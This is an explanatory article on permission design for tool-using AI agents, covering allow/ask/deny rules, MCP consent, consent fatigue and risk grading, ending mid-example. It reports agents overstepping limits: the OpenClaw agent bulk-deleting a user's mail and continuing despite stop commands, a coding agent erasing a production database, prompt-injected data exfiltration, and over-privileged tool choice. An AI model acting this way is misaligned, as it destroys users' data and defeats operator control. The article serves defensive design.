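# Permission design for AI agents: opt-in tool access, broad prohibition and consent fatigue

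## What an agent's permissions are and who sets them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write text. It acts through tools, which are named operations such as "send email" or "delete file", each with a description and a list of arguments. An agent's permissions are the rules that determine which tools it can use, what it can use them on, and whether a person has to agree first. The operator is the person or organisation that sets those rules or answers the agent's requests. In a household or small office, the operator is usually also the user. In a company, the operator and the user are often different, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate layers of authority. The user's request starts the task and limits it, while the organisation that deploys the agent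 picks the tools, issues the credentials and writes the policy. A user can therefore ask for something that the organisation has prohibited.

Computer systems have had permissions for decades, but older designs assumed that somebody knew a program's purpose in advance. The developer of a phone app can list what the app needs because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed program, because the model works out the steps from whatever request someone types. Their example is a request to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The job needs write access to a single comment box and nothing else on the site. A request to summarise the same issue would need different permissions.

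The running example is an invented office assistant with twelve tools: search mail, read mail, send mail, read calendar, change calendar, read files, write files, delete files, fetch web pages, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), pay invoices, and manage user accounts. On an ordinary day it makes 200 tool calls, each a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Of these, 150 only read something, 40 make reversible changes such as moving a meeting, and 10 send something out or do something irreversible.

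### The path of one tool call

Suppose the operator tells the assistant to email the March sales summary to the firm's accountant. The host, the application that runs the agent and enforces its permissions, first needs a list of tools. Many hosts get it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers, whose current version dates from 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host's client software sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema of the arguments it expects (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The host puts this list into the model's input together with the operator's message.

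The model then produces a structured request, which is only text, to call the "send mail" tool with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the same loop in open-source agents that people run on their own machines. The runtime parses the model's output, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, until the task is finished or a step limit is reached. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. Ordinary software turns its text into a sent email, and that software can stop the call at five points.

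The earliest control on an agent's permissions is the list of tools the host shows the model. If the host omits "send mail", the model has no description of that tool and will normally do something else, such as draft the message without sending it.

The host then checks the call by comparing the name of the requested tool with the operator's rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built this check as a proxy, a program between the agent and the tool server that forwards each call, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

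A tool's name reveals little about the risk of a call, which is why the separate check on the arguments matters. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who permanently allows a file-search tool while the agent looks for prices in a sales folder. Later in the job, the agent uses the tool to search the whole home directory. The host has a rule for the tool but none for the folder, so it runs the search without asking, and an email tool that the user has also approved can then send the files out. Similarly, the office assistant's "send mail" call is routine when it sends the sales summary to the accountant, but a serious leak when it sends the payroll to a stranger.

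The credential is the password or token that the host presents to the mail service. The host cannot send mail with a read-only token, even if its own rules allow sending. MCP also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credential covers. A valid credential establishes who is calling, but Surapani and colleagues insist that it does not establish whether the person behind the task authorised this particular action.

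The last is the sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. If the payroll folder lies outside it, the agent cannot attach the payroll. The sandbox matters most for a tool like "run shell commands", since a shell command could contact a mail server directly without using "send mail". How well such barriers hold depends on how they are built. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues evaluated, file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so no privilege boundary protects it from an attacker who subverts that code.

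### Four treatments of a tool

An operator's decision about a tool comes down to one of four treatments.

| Treatment | Does the model receive the tool's description? | What the host does with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | Rejects it as a call to an unavailable tool |
| Allowed | Yes | Runs it without a question |
| Ask | Yes | Stops and sends the operator an approval request |
| Denied | Yes | Refuses it and returns the refusal to the model |

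Li and colleagues and Yan both use allowing, asking and denying, which take effect when the agent calls a tool. Hiding takes effect earlier, on the list of tools. An approval request is the message that pauses the agent until a person allows or denies the action. These treatments can apply to a tool's arguments as well as to the whole tool. For example, the assistant might read files freely in the sales folder, ask before reading other folders, and be denied access to payroll. A standing rule is a decision the operator makes in advance for a whole class of calls. If several rules match a call, Yan's proxy applies the most restrictive one, and if none match, it sends the call to the operator.

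### Why an instruction is not a permission

Operators often set an agent's limits by writing an instruction into its prompt. In February 2026, such an instruction failed to stop an agent from deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, according to her own posts, reproduced in Willison (2026). She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's input. By her account, the condensed version had lost the instruction. The agent began to delete her mail in bulk. She typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the commands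 kept running. She ran to the computer, and in an exchange quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she wrote that the deletions ended only when she had killed all the processes on it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

This is one self-reported case, and PC Gamer (2026) raised doubts about it, including the possibility that none of it was real. The outlet also reported a claim that OpenClaw aborts if sent the word "stop" alone, but the screenshots show no such message. If the claim is right, it supports the point, because the software would recognise one exact command while Yue's pleas reached the model as more text to interpret.

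According to the OECD's summary, which is labeled as AI-generated, the agent ignored a safety rule, but Yue says the rule was no longer in the agent's input. If she is right, a more obedient model would not have helped, because it could not follow a rule it no longer had. Hiding a "delete mail" tool would not have helped either, since the screenshots show the agent working through shell commands. An "ask" rule on those commands, enforced by the host, would have held the first deletion until she answered. A mail credential without the right to delete would have blocked it.

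Li and colleagues list a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive operations. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such instructions can fail. Training or telling a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the probability changes with the rest of the input. A guard that refuses correctly 99 times in 100 still fails once, and an attacker can exploit that failure without breaking into anything. The attacker can plant text in a web page or an email to try to make the agent follow someone else's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.

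Instructions are still useful. They are easy to add, they shape what the agent attempts, and Yue's worked for weeks. They make a bad request less likely, but permissions determine what happens when one arrives.

### Opt-in visibility and broad prohibition

The vocabulary for judging permissions comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles. Three of them bear directly on agents. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless someone has explicitly allowed it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. Least privilege means that a program holds only the access its current job needs. Psychological acceptability means that the controls are easy enough for people to routinely apply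 them correctly. The 1975 paper also describes an early form of the approval request. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

Fail-safe defaults, which leave tools off until an operator switches them on, make mistakes easier to catch safely. If the operator of the office assistant forgets to switch on "change calendar", the mistake shows up the first time a meeting fails to move. When tools are on by default, an operator who forgets to switch off "manage user accounts" may discover the mistake only after it has caused damage.

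Two designs follow the principle. They differ in their starting state and in whether the operator can see and change it. Opt-in visibility lists every capability and keeps each one off until the operator enables it. The assistant's operator would see twelve switches, all off, and might turn on the mail, calendar and file-reading tools in the first week and "pay invoices" in the second, or never. Broad prohibition turns off a whole class of tools or actions and gives the operator no ordinary way to enable just one of them. A rule that the assistant may not move money or run code removes "pay invoices", "run shell commands" and any similar tool that a server adds later.

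Opt-in tool access and broad prohibition both start with tools turned off. They differ in whether a user can see the setting and change it, which can depend on the user's role. A company's administrator may have a full list of switches and leave shell commands off for everyone. The administrator can turn them back on, but the setting is a prohibition for employees who can't see or change it.

The principle of least privilege favors many narrow permissions, each fitted to the task, while psychological acceptability favors a few decisions in plain terms. This conflict mostly affects opt-in visibility, because the operator has to understand a list of tools. Broad prohibition removes the need for that list but also blocks useful work. For example, a ban on payments stops a harmless payment along with the harmful ones.

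### What the protocol requires on consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves permissions almost entirely to the host. The overview in its July 2026 draft says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. The 2025 edition already called for user consent to all data access and operations. But the draft overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and advises developers to build consent flows into their own applications.

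The MCP specification does little to oblige applications to ask the user. Words such as "MUST" are binding only in capitals, and the sentence on consent uses a lower-case "must". For human oversight, the current tools page uses "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation: there should always be a person able to deny a call, applications should show which tools the model can see, and clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and display a tool's inputs before sending them. Two hosts that both support MCP can therefore differ completely in what they ask the user. The current specification does contain some binding security requirements. Servers must validate inputs and implement access controls, and clients must treat a server's own labels for its tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. Mohiuddin, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force,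 a standards body, overstates the case in claiming that the specification has no normative security requirements.

Asking for consent before literally every call would also burden the user. The office assistant would send 200 approval requests a day, or about one every two and a half minutes over eight hours, and three quarters of them would concern reading. This can lead to consent fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they repeat, until approving becomes a habit. Li and colleagues describe its two usual forms: people click "Allow" by reflex, or they grant a blanket permission to stop the questions. Asking only about the 10 calls a day that send something out or cannot be reversed would reduce the requests to one every 48 minutes, but 40 changes a day would go through without approval.

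Every choice about permissions is therefore a trade-off between useful work done, harm prevented and operator attention used. Yan's experiment measured useful work as required actions completed, harm prevented as overreach blocked (actions beyond what the task required or authorised), and attention as prompts and time spent on supervision. Harm prevented is hard to measure outside a laboratory because prevented accidents can't be observed. Yan could count it only because the script of the simulated day fixed in advance which 7 of its 18 actions went too far. The assistant's "pay invoices" tool illustrates the trade-off. If the tool is hidden, it requires no attention, but the suppliers don't get paid. If it is allowed, the assistant pays every invoice promptly, including forged ones. If it is set to "ask", the assistant can pay the suppliers and forged invoices can be stopped, provided that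 the person answering still reads the requests.

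## Listing what each tool can do

Before setting a tool's permissions, an operator needs to know what the tool can do. Developers write the entries in the host's tool list to help a model pick the right tool, and they leave out much of what the operator needs to know. The operator therefore needs a second list of what could happen when each tool runs.

The office assistant's twelve tools fit on one page, but real lists can be much longer. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official MCP registry. Among the 195 that started, the median server offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300, so an operator who connects a few servers may have dozens of tools to grade. Agents are also making more use of tools that change something outside the agent. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model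 Context Protocol Applications*, cite an analysis of 177,436 public tools in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Why names are a poor guide

Li and colleagues concluded that "tool identity is a poor proxy for security risk" from the case of the file-search tool that went from price data to the whole home directory. If one tool both lists and deletes files, an operator who permits it for listing also permits it to delete. The inventory therefore has to cover the arguments each tool accepts. For "read files", the operator would write down which folders the tool can open, and for "send mail", which addresses it can reach.

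The credential behind a tool matters just as much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub, a site for storing and managing code, through GitHub's MCP server. The user signs in with a classic personal access token that carries the "repo" scope, a label that limits what the token's holder can do. With that scope, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

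GitHub (2026) announced in January that its server now detects a classic token's scopes and hides the tools that the token does not permit. A broad token still produces a long list. A token that can only read one repository would be enough for the summary, but it would not let the agent fix a failing build if the user asked for that next, because the fix requires writing code. An inventory can at least show the excess access if it records, beside each tool, the credential the tool uses and everything else that credential permits.

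Unneeded tools can cause problems even when nobody attacks the agent, because models do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

### Grading by consequence

An operator mostly needs to know four things about a tool: what kind of action it takes, how sensitive the data it handles is, which outsiders it affects, and whether the operator can undo the result.

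Yan turns the first three into dimensions with fixed labels. Action type covers reading or searching, creating, modifying or managing, deleting, sending, spending, executing code, controlling something physical, handling credentials or identity, and anything else. A tool can have several action labels. Data sensitivity records whether the tool handles health, credential or identity, financial, location or personal-communication data. Externality separates actions that affect only the user's own environment from those that affect other people, money or the physical world. Yan keeps action type and sensitivity separate because an action like opening a bank record is only a read but involves sensitive information.

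Reversibility needs its own column because none of the three dimensions shows whether a tool's actions can be undone. Operators can use the definition in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which calls a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This means grading a tool by the worst thing it can do, even if its usual work is harmless. People and models can still disagree about what counts as irreversible. When two human annotators checked a sample of the study's model-generated labels, all five disagreements about destructiveness concerned actions that the models had labelled destructive but the people judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

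The table below grades each of the office assistant's tools by the worst that an ordinary call to it could do. The grades apply if the firm's file store keeps old versions of edited files but has no recycle bin for deleted ones.

| Tool | Kind of action | Sensitive data within reach | Who outside is affected | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Read | Personal communication | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
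| Read mail | Read | Personal communication | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Send mail | Send | Anything the agent quotes or attaches | Recipients | No |
| Read calendar | Read | Location, personal communication | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Change calendar | Create, modify, delete | Location | Invited guests | Yes, though guests may have acted on it |
| Read files | Read | Financial and identity data, including payroll | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
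| Write files | Create, modify | Same as "read files" | Nobody | Yes, from the old version |
| Delete files | Delete | Same as "read files" | Nobody | No |
| Fetch web pages | Read | None on its own | The site that receives the request | No, once the request has gone |
| Run shell commands | Execute, and through it almost any other kind | Everything the computer account can open | Anyone the computer can reach | Often not |
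| Pay invoices | Spend | Financial | Whoever receives the money | Rarely |
| Manage user accounts | Modify, handle credentials | Credentials and identity | Whoever gains or loses access | In part: access yes, disclosure no |

Rating each row with a single number can leave out how confidential the data is. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. They deliberately leave confidentiality out of these weights and account for it separately. "Read files" therefore scores 1 whether the assistant opens the lunch menu or the payroll, and an operator who sorted the table by that number alone would rank the payroll among the safest things the assistant touches. It is better to split the row by folder, so that the payroll gets its own grade.

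"Run shell commands" is harder to split because its argument is itself a small program. In practice, it gets the worst grade in every column, at least until the operator limits what the commands can reach.

### Letting a model do the sorting

Operators can grade twelve tools by hand, but grading several hundred is tedious enough that they will want a model to do it. Yan tested a language model that read each tool's name, description and argument schema and labelled the tool on the three dimensions. Yan started with 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each of these independently. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on standard measures where 1 is perfect agreement.

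Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of these unseen tools. Its main action matched for 90.0%, ignoring missing or extra secondary labels. This second figure overstates how reliable the labels would be for permission rules. If a calendar tool also emails the guests, a model that labels it "modify" and misses "send" has the main action right, but a rule against sending would not stop the tool. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on externality.

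Simpler methods did worse than the model, which gave the full set of labels for 72.5% of the 120 tools. Matching keywords such as "delete" in the name or description did so for 43.3%. Sorting tools into broad read, write and admin scopes, roughly as GitHub's classic tokens do, did so for 16.7%.

Yan simulated a standing rule of "never" for each kind of action to test the effect of these errors in practice. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When Yan sent cases where the model reported low confidence to a person, the share of prohibited tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. If an operator banned deletion and had 50 tools that could delete something, about seven would get past the ban using the model's labels alone, and five or six would with human review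 added.

The improvement was small because the model was rarely unsure. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yet when Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels changed between runs for five of them. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. Yan chose hard cases on purpose, so the error rate on an ordinary list is probably lower, but the test also left out misleading descriptions and prompt injection, which would push it up. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. (Yan's experiment with 113 people used labels that researchers had checked beforehand, so these errors did not affect it.)

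Automatic labelling is still reasonable for a first draft. A person should then check mainly the tools that the model marked as harmless, because a mistake there lets an action through without asking the user, while the opposite mistake causes an annoying question. Checking only the low-confidence labels would miss most of the errors. The operator should also save the corrected labels, because a new run may label an ambiguous tool differently.

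### What servers declare about their own tools

Both the model and the human labellers in Yan's test assumed the descriptions were accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one mismatch. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. The comparison relied on a language model, but when the researchers checked 400 of its verdicts by hand, they found only 13 errors.

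Many of these mismatches would not endanger anyone. In the most common kind, 35.4% of cases, the description overstated what the code did. Undeclared side effects are worse for permissions. They made up 24.8% of cases, or about one tool in forty across the collection, and include hidden changes to files or settings, heavy use of computing resources, and data sent to outside services. The researchers give the example of a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. Neither a person nor a model could grade that tool correctly from its description. Because 8.27% of servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, an operator who finds one misdescribed tool has good reason to recheck the server's other tools.

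MCP servers can also attach risk labels to their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the standard's maintainers, describes four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a server omits the hints, the protocol defaults to the cautious answer for all four. The maintainers acknowledge that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

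In Afsar's random sample of locally installed servers, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints, with 72 servers labelling every tool and 122 labelling none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the hints were widely used but too coarse, because they cannot fully express whether someone can compensate for an effect after it has happened. That is close to the question in the last column of the table, so the operator still has to do part of the grading even when a server's hints are accurate.

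From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. They estimate that 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint and 20% have only the hint, but this split is uncertain. In 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits they examined, a destructive hint did not change how the host handled a call.

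Hosts could follow the protocol's cautious defaults and ask users about every tool that its server has not marked as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect by pairing each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. At present, a destructive call would run with no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. This policy would cut that to 5.4%, all of them pairs in which the server declares the destructive tool safe. But users would also face more questions about harmless tools. For tools that an automatic filter had wrongly flagged as dangerous, the share of pairs in which users face a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

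When compiling the inventory, an operator loses little by accepting an unfamiliar server's hint that a tool is destructive, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. A read-only hint removes a safeguard, so it is worth accepting only if the operator has other reasons to trust the server, for example because the firm runs it.

### Tools that are dangerous together

Some dangers appear only when an agent holds several tools, so grading each tool correctly can still miss them. The best-known case combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from planted ones, a prompt injection can induce an agent with all three capabilities to read private data and send it out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported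 case in which one broad token gave an agent all three, and an instruction in a public GitHub repository led it to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

This can easily happen with two of the office assistant's tools, "read mail" and "fetch web pages". Both have "read" in the action column, and an operator trying to reduce approval requests would probably allow both. Suppose the assistant reads an email from a supplier and then opens the supplier's website to check a delivery date. The mailbox contains private correspondence and text from anyone who has the firm's address. Fetching a page sends a request to an outside server, and the agent decides what goes into that request. The agent therefore has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, although "send mail" never ran and neither tool changed anything in the office. It needs both tools for this,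 because reading mail alone gives it no outside channel and fetching pages alone gives it nothing private to disclose.

Model Context Protocol makes the same point about a mail-search tool, whose risk depends on what else is in the session. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no server's author can rate the risk of the combination. Checking every pair by hand soon becomes impractical, as twelve tools make 66 pairs and forty make 780. An easier method is to mark each tool for the three properties and see which ones the whole set has. In the example, "read mail" is marked for private data and untrusted text, and "fetch web pages" is marked for untrusted text and outside communication.

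Parkinson and colleagues propose that software should keep this tally during a session. Properties stay with the session even after the agent gives up the tool that introduced them, because the model's input still contains what the agent read. The system raises the cost of extra access as the session approaches a forbidden combination, multiplying it by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. An assistant that had read mail would already have two of the properties, so the system would refuse its request for web access.

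Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from answering any email it had read, since reading brings in private data and untrusted text, and replying is outside communication. That would make an office assistant much less useful. A milder version, which the maintainers' post quotes from a reader of Willison's newsletter, would block such actions or require a person's approval once the session has taken in untrusted text. Little evidence supports either version yet, and Parkinson and colleagues present theirs as a proposal, leaving open how well it would work in practice.

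Some combinations of permissions are risky even without planted text. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can grant access to someone else. "Manage user accounts" lets the office assistant do this, so denying it the payroll folder achieves little if it can add another account to the group that reads payroll. Parisel extends the argument to several agents, treating one as able to influence another if it can write to something the other reads. The theory identifies arrangements worth checking but doesn't show that any agent has used them.

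Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and listed limits on combined access among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. An operator therefore cannot assume that the host will detect when adding a tool creates a dangerous combination. Until hosts do, the operator has to check each new tool against the marks of those already switched on.

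## Keeping tools off until someone enables them

With opt-in visibility, the operator sees every tool the host could offer, including its current state and what could happen if it ran, while the model receives only the tools the operator has switched on. For the office assistant, the operator might see twelve tools while the model receives descriptions of seven. A host can also give the model the names of some tools that are off, without their descriptions, so that it can request them.

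An operator may not notice when the tools requested in the settings file differ from those that reach the model. In OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident, a sandboxed session has an extra filter on tools. This filter can remove all of a mail server's tools before they reach the model, even when the server loads successfully. The operator then sees a working connection, but the agent has no mail tools. OpenClaw has a diagnostic command for this fault. An operator's list is most useful if it shows which tools reached the model, since the settings file shows only which ones somebody requested.

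### Hidden tools and denied tools

A host can stop an agent from paying invoices by hiding the "pay invoices" tool or by denying every call to it. Both methods prevent payment if the host enforces them, but the choice affects what the agent attempts, what it learns from a refusal, and whether anyone finds out that the tool would have been useful.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models choose a forbidden tool they can see. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 tasks that tempted an agent towards a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. With no guidance, the three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, they still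 chose one in 4% to 37%. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list the models saw, the rate was necessarily zero.

A host that showed the tools but refused the calls would have prevented the same harm, so for an operator whose host enforces permissions, these figures measure wasted attempts. They are also somewhat high, because Uppala required the models to call a tool every time.

A second run let the models decline to call a tool and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. The two weaker models made fewer pointless calls when the forbidden tools were hidden than when they were visible but prohibited in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly called nothing in 86% of cases, up from 35%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 29%, up from 13%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 99%. With the tools hidden, Llama still responded to 71% of the impossible requests by calling a tool that could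 not do the job. Hiding tools did not reliably help on 140 requests that the permitted tools could satisfy. Compared with the written prohibition, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

Tool descriptions also take up room in the model's input. Uppala estimates that a list of permitted tools for a 500-tool registry would add about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every request. The added length hardly matters for an assistant with twelve tools.

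Refusals can disclose information. If the host refuses to open a payroll file, the agent learns that the file probably exists, and *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes how an attacker can use an agent's later actions to pass on what a refusal revealed. Hiding the tool avoids this, but it can also keep useful information from the operator. Denied calls are logged, so an operator who saw ten denied calls to "pay invoices" would learn that people want the assistant to pay invoices. With a hidden tool, the operator depends on the model to state that it cannot do the job. In Uppala's second run, the models explicitly refused only 22% to 37% of the impossible requests when the tools were hidden, although some of their other answers may have asked for clarification.

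It therefore makes sense to hide tools that the operator does not expect the agent to need. If the operator wants to hear about demand for a tool, they should at least give the model the tool's name.

### When two tools can do the same job

A refusal or an error can also push an agent towards another tool. The assistant could use "run shell commands" to do almost everything that "write files" does, and much more. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of this kind of choice, which covered 11 agents in 544 scenarios. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a task and six tools, three with narrow access and three with broad access. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six could complete the task alone. In one example, an agent that needs to look up a calendar entry can use a calendar reader or a tool that also opens the user's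 email and files.

The researchers let each agent take up to five turns and made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used any broad tool before it had tried every narrow one. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases, with Qwen3-8B highest at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

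These rates combine the agents' first choices with their reactions to errors. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool first in only 5 cases. It switched to one in 13 cases after one narrow tool failed and in 35 cases after two failed, although a third narrow tool would have worked. An operator who watched the model only when no tools failed would have seen almost none of the problem. The errors in the test were not refusals, so the results do not show how agents react to a denied call.

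Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was an instruction to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to a broader one, which helped, but less as errors accumulated. Another was general safety training, which did little to improve tool choice. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still use an administrator's tool for a harmless one. For Ministral 8B, the training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

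Targeted training worked better. Models first learned from examples of careful tool choice and were then rewarded for finishing with narrow tools. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and to 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts, with little loss on general tests. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

The best retrained model still used a broad tool unnecessarily in almost one case in five. If a narrow tool can do the job, the operator should leave the broader one off, because an agent cannot escalate to a tool that the host will not run. This is a reason to enable "write files" for the assistant and leave "run shell commands" off.

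### Why a hidden tool still needs a check on the call

Hiding a tool only removes it from the model's input. The model can still output the tool's name, by guessing it or copying it from text an attacker planted, and a host that runs any tool the model names will run the hidden one.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models a list of 10 of the 100 tools in a registry and sent each model 60 prompts designed to provoke bad calls. The models called nonexistent tools 3 times in 600 prompts when the interface restricted their output to the format of the listed tools. They did so 34 times when the interface let them write calls as text for a program to parse, as many MCP connections do, and they invented names such as "wipe_disk" and "grant_admin". Rates should be lower with ordinary prompts. The models very rarely called real tools that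 were missing from the list, but prompt injection could supply the exact name of such a tool.

Before running a call, the host should check that the tool exists, that the operator has enabled it, and that the arguments match the tool's description. Uppala's proxy, for example, checks the agent's role a second time when a call arrives. According to Pimcore's *Tool Security Reference*, which covers agents on a platform for managing product data, the software rejects a call to a blocked tool even if the model has invented it, and records the denial.

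The check also has to run somewhere that neither the agent nor the user can bypass. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which covers agents in healthcare, warns that a logged-in user with an intercepting proxy can get around checks in the client software, and recommends role-based access controls on the MCP server. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* lists two related faults: leaving access decisions to the agent's own reasoning, and keeping the register of approved tools as a document that no software enforces. In both cases access appears to be controlled, but the agent can call any tool it can reach.

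Two tools can also share a name when a host combines several servers. Iyer gave the ten models a combined list from four servers and recorded 154 faulty calls. In 52, the name belonged to tools on two equally trusted servers, and in 62, a less trusted server had copied the name of a trusted server's tool. A rule that enables "delete_file" without naming the server could therefore enable the wrong tool. Operators should include the server's name in the rule wherever the host allows it.

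### Which rule wins

Current products differ in which tools are on by default and in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Docker's *Permissions* covers the company's software for running agents, and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* covers Azure SRE Agent, an assistant for people who keep cloud services running.

| Product | Starting state | If rules conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pimcore | Reading and searching files on; creating and editing files and fetching web pages off; shell blocked | The agent's settings cannot lift the shell block |
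| OpenClaw | New local set-ups get a bundle of tools called "coding" | Deny beats allow |
| Docker | Read-only tools run, and all others ask | Deny beats allow, and allow beats ask |
| Microsoft | Existing approval settings apply until someone adds a policy | Deny beats allow, and allow beats ask, but an administrator's script can override all three |

Pimcore comes closest to opt-in visibility. An operator enables web access or file editing by adding the tool's name to the "includeSdkTools" list in an agent's settings file. This makes the tool visible to the model and also approves every later call. Pimcore limits the consequences by confining file tools to two folders for each session. Folder limits don't reduce the damage from tools such as "send mail", so an operator needs to be able to make those tools visible without approving every call.

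The order of rules matters most when an operator wants to be asked. In the products from Docker and Microsoft, a call that matches both an "allow" and an "ask" rule runs without a prompt. Someone who has allowed every command beginning with "git" and then adds "ask" for "git push" will never be asked about a push. Yan's proxy instead applies the most restrictive match. Other settings can also suppress the prompt. Microsoft's agent approves "ask" calls automatically in its autonomous mode, and three of Docker's four safety modes override an "ask" rule in the agent's own file.

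OpenClaw treats "write" and "apply_patch", which both change files, as separate tools. Allowing "write" also enables "apply_patch" for compatible models, but denying "write" leaves "apply_patch" available. An operator who wants to prevent all file changes has to deny the whole group of file tools or deny each one by name.

The office assistant's settings could look like this. The file combines Docker's patterns with a list of enabled tools like Pimcore's, but no product reads this exact format.

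```yaml
enabled:
  - search_mail
  - read_mail
  - send_mail
  - read_calendar
  - change_calendar
  - read_files
  - write_files

permissions:
  deny:
    - "read_files:path=/office/payroll/*"
    - "write_files:path=/office/payroll/*"
  allow:
    - "search_mail"
    - "read_mail"
    - "read_calendar"
    - "change_calendar"
    - "read_files:path=/office/sales/*"
    - "write_files:path=/office/sales/*"
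  ask:
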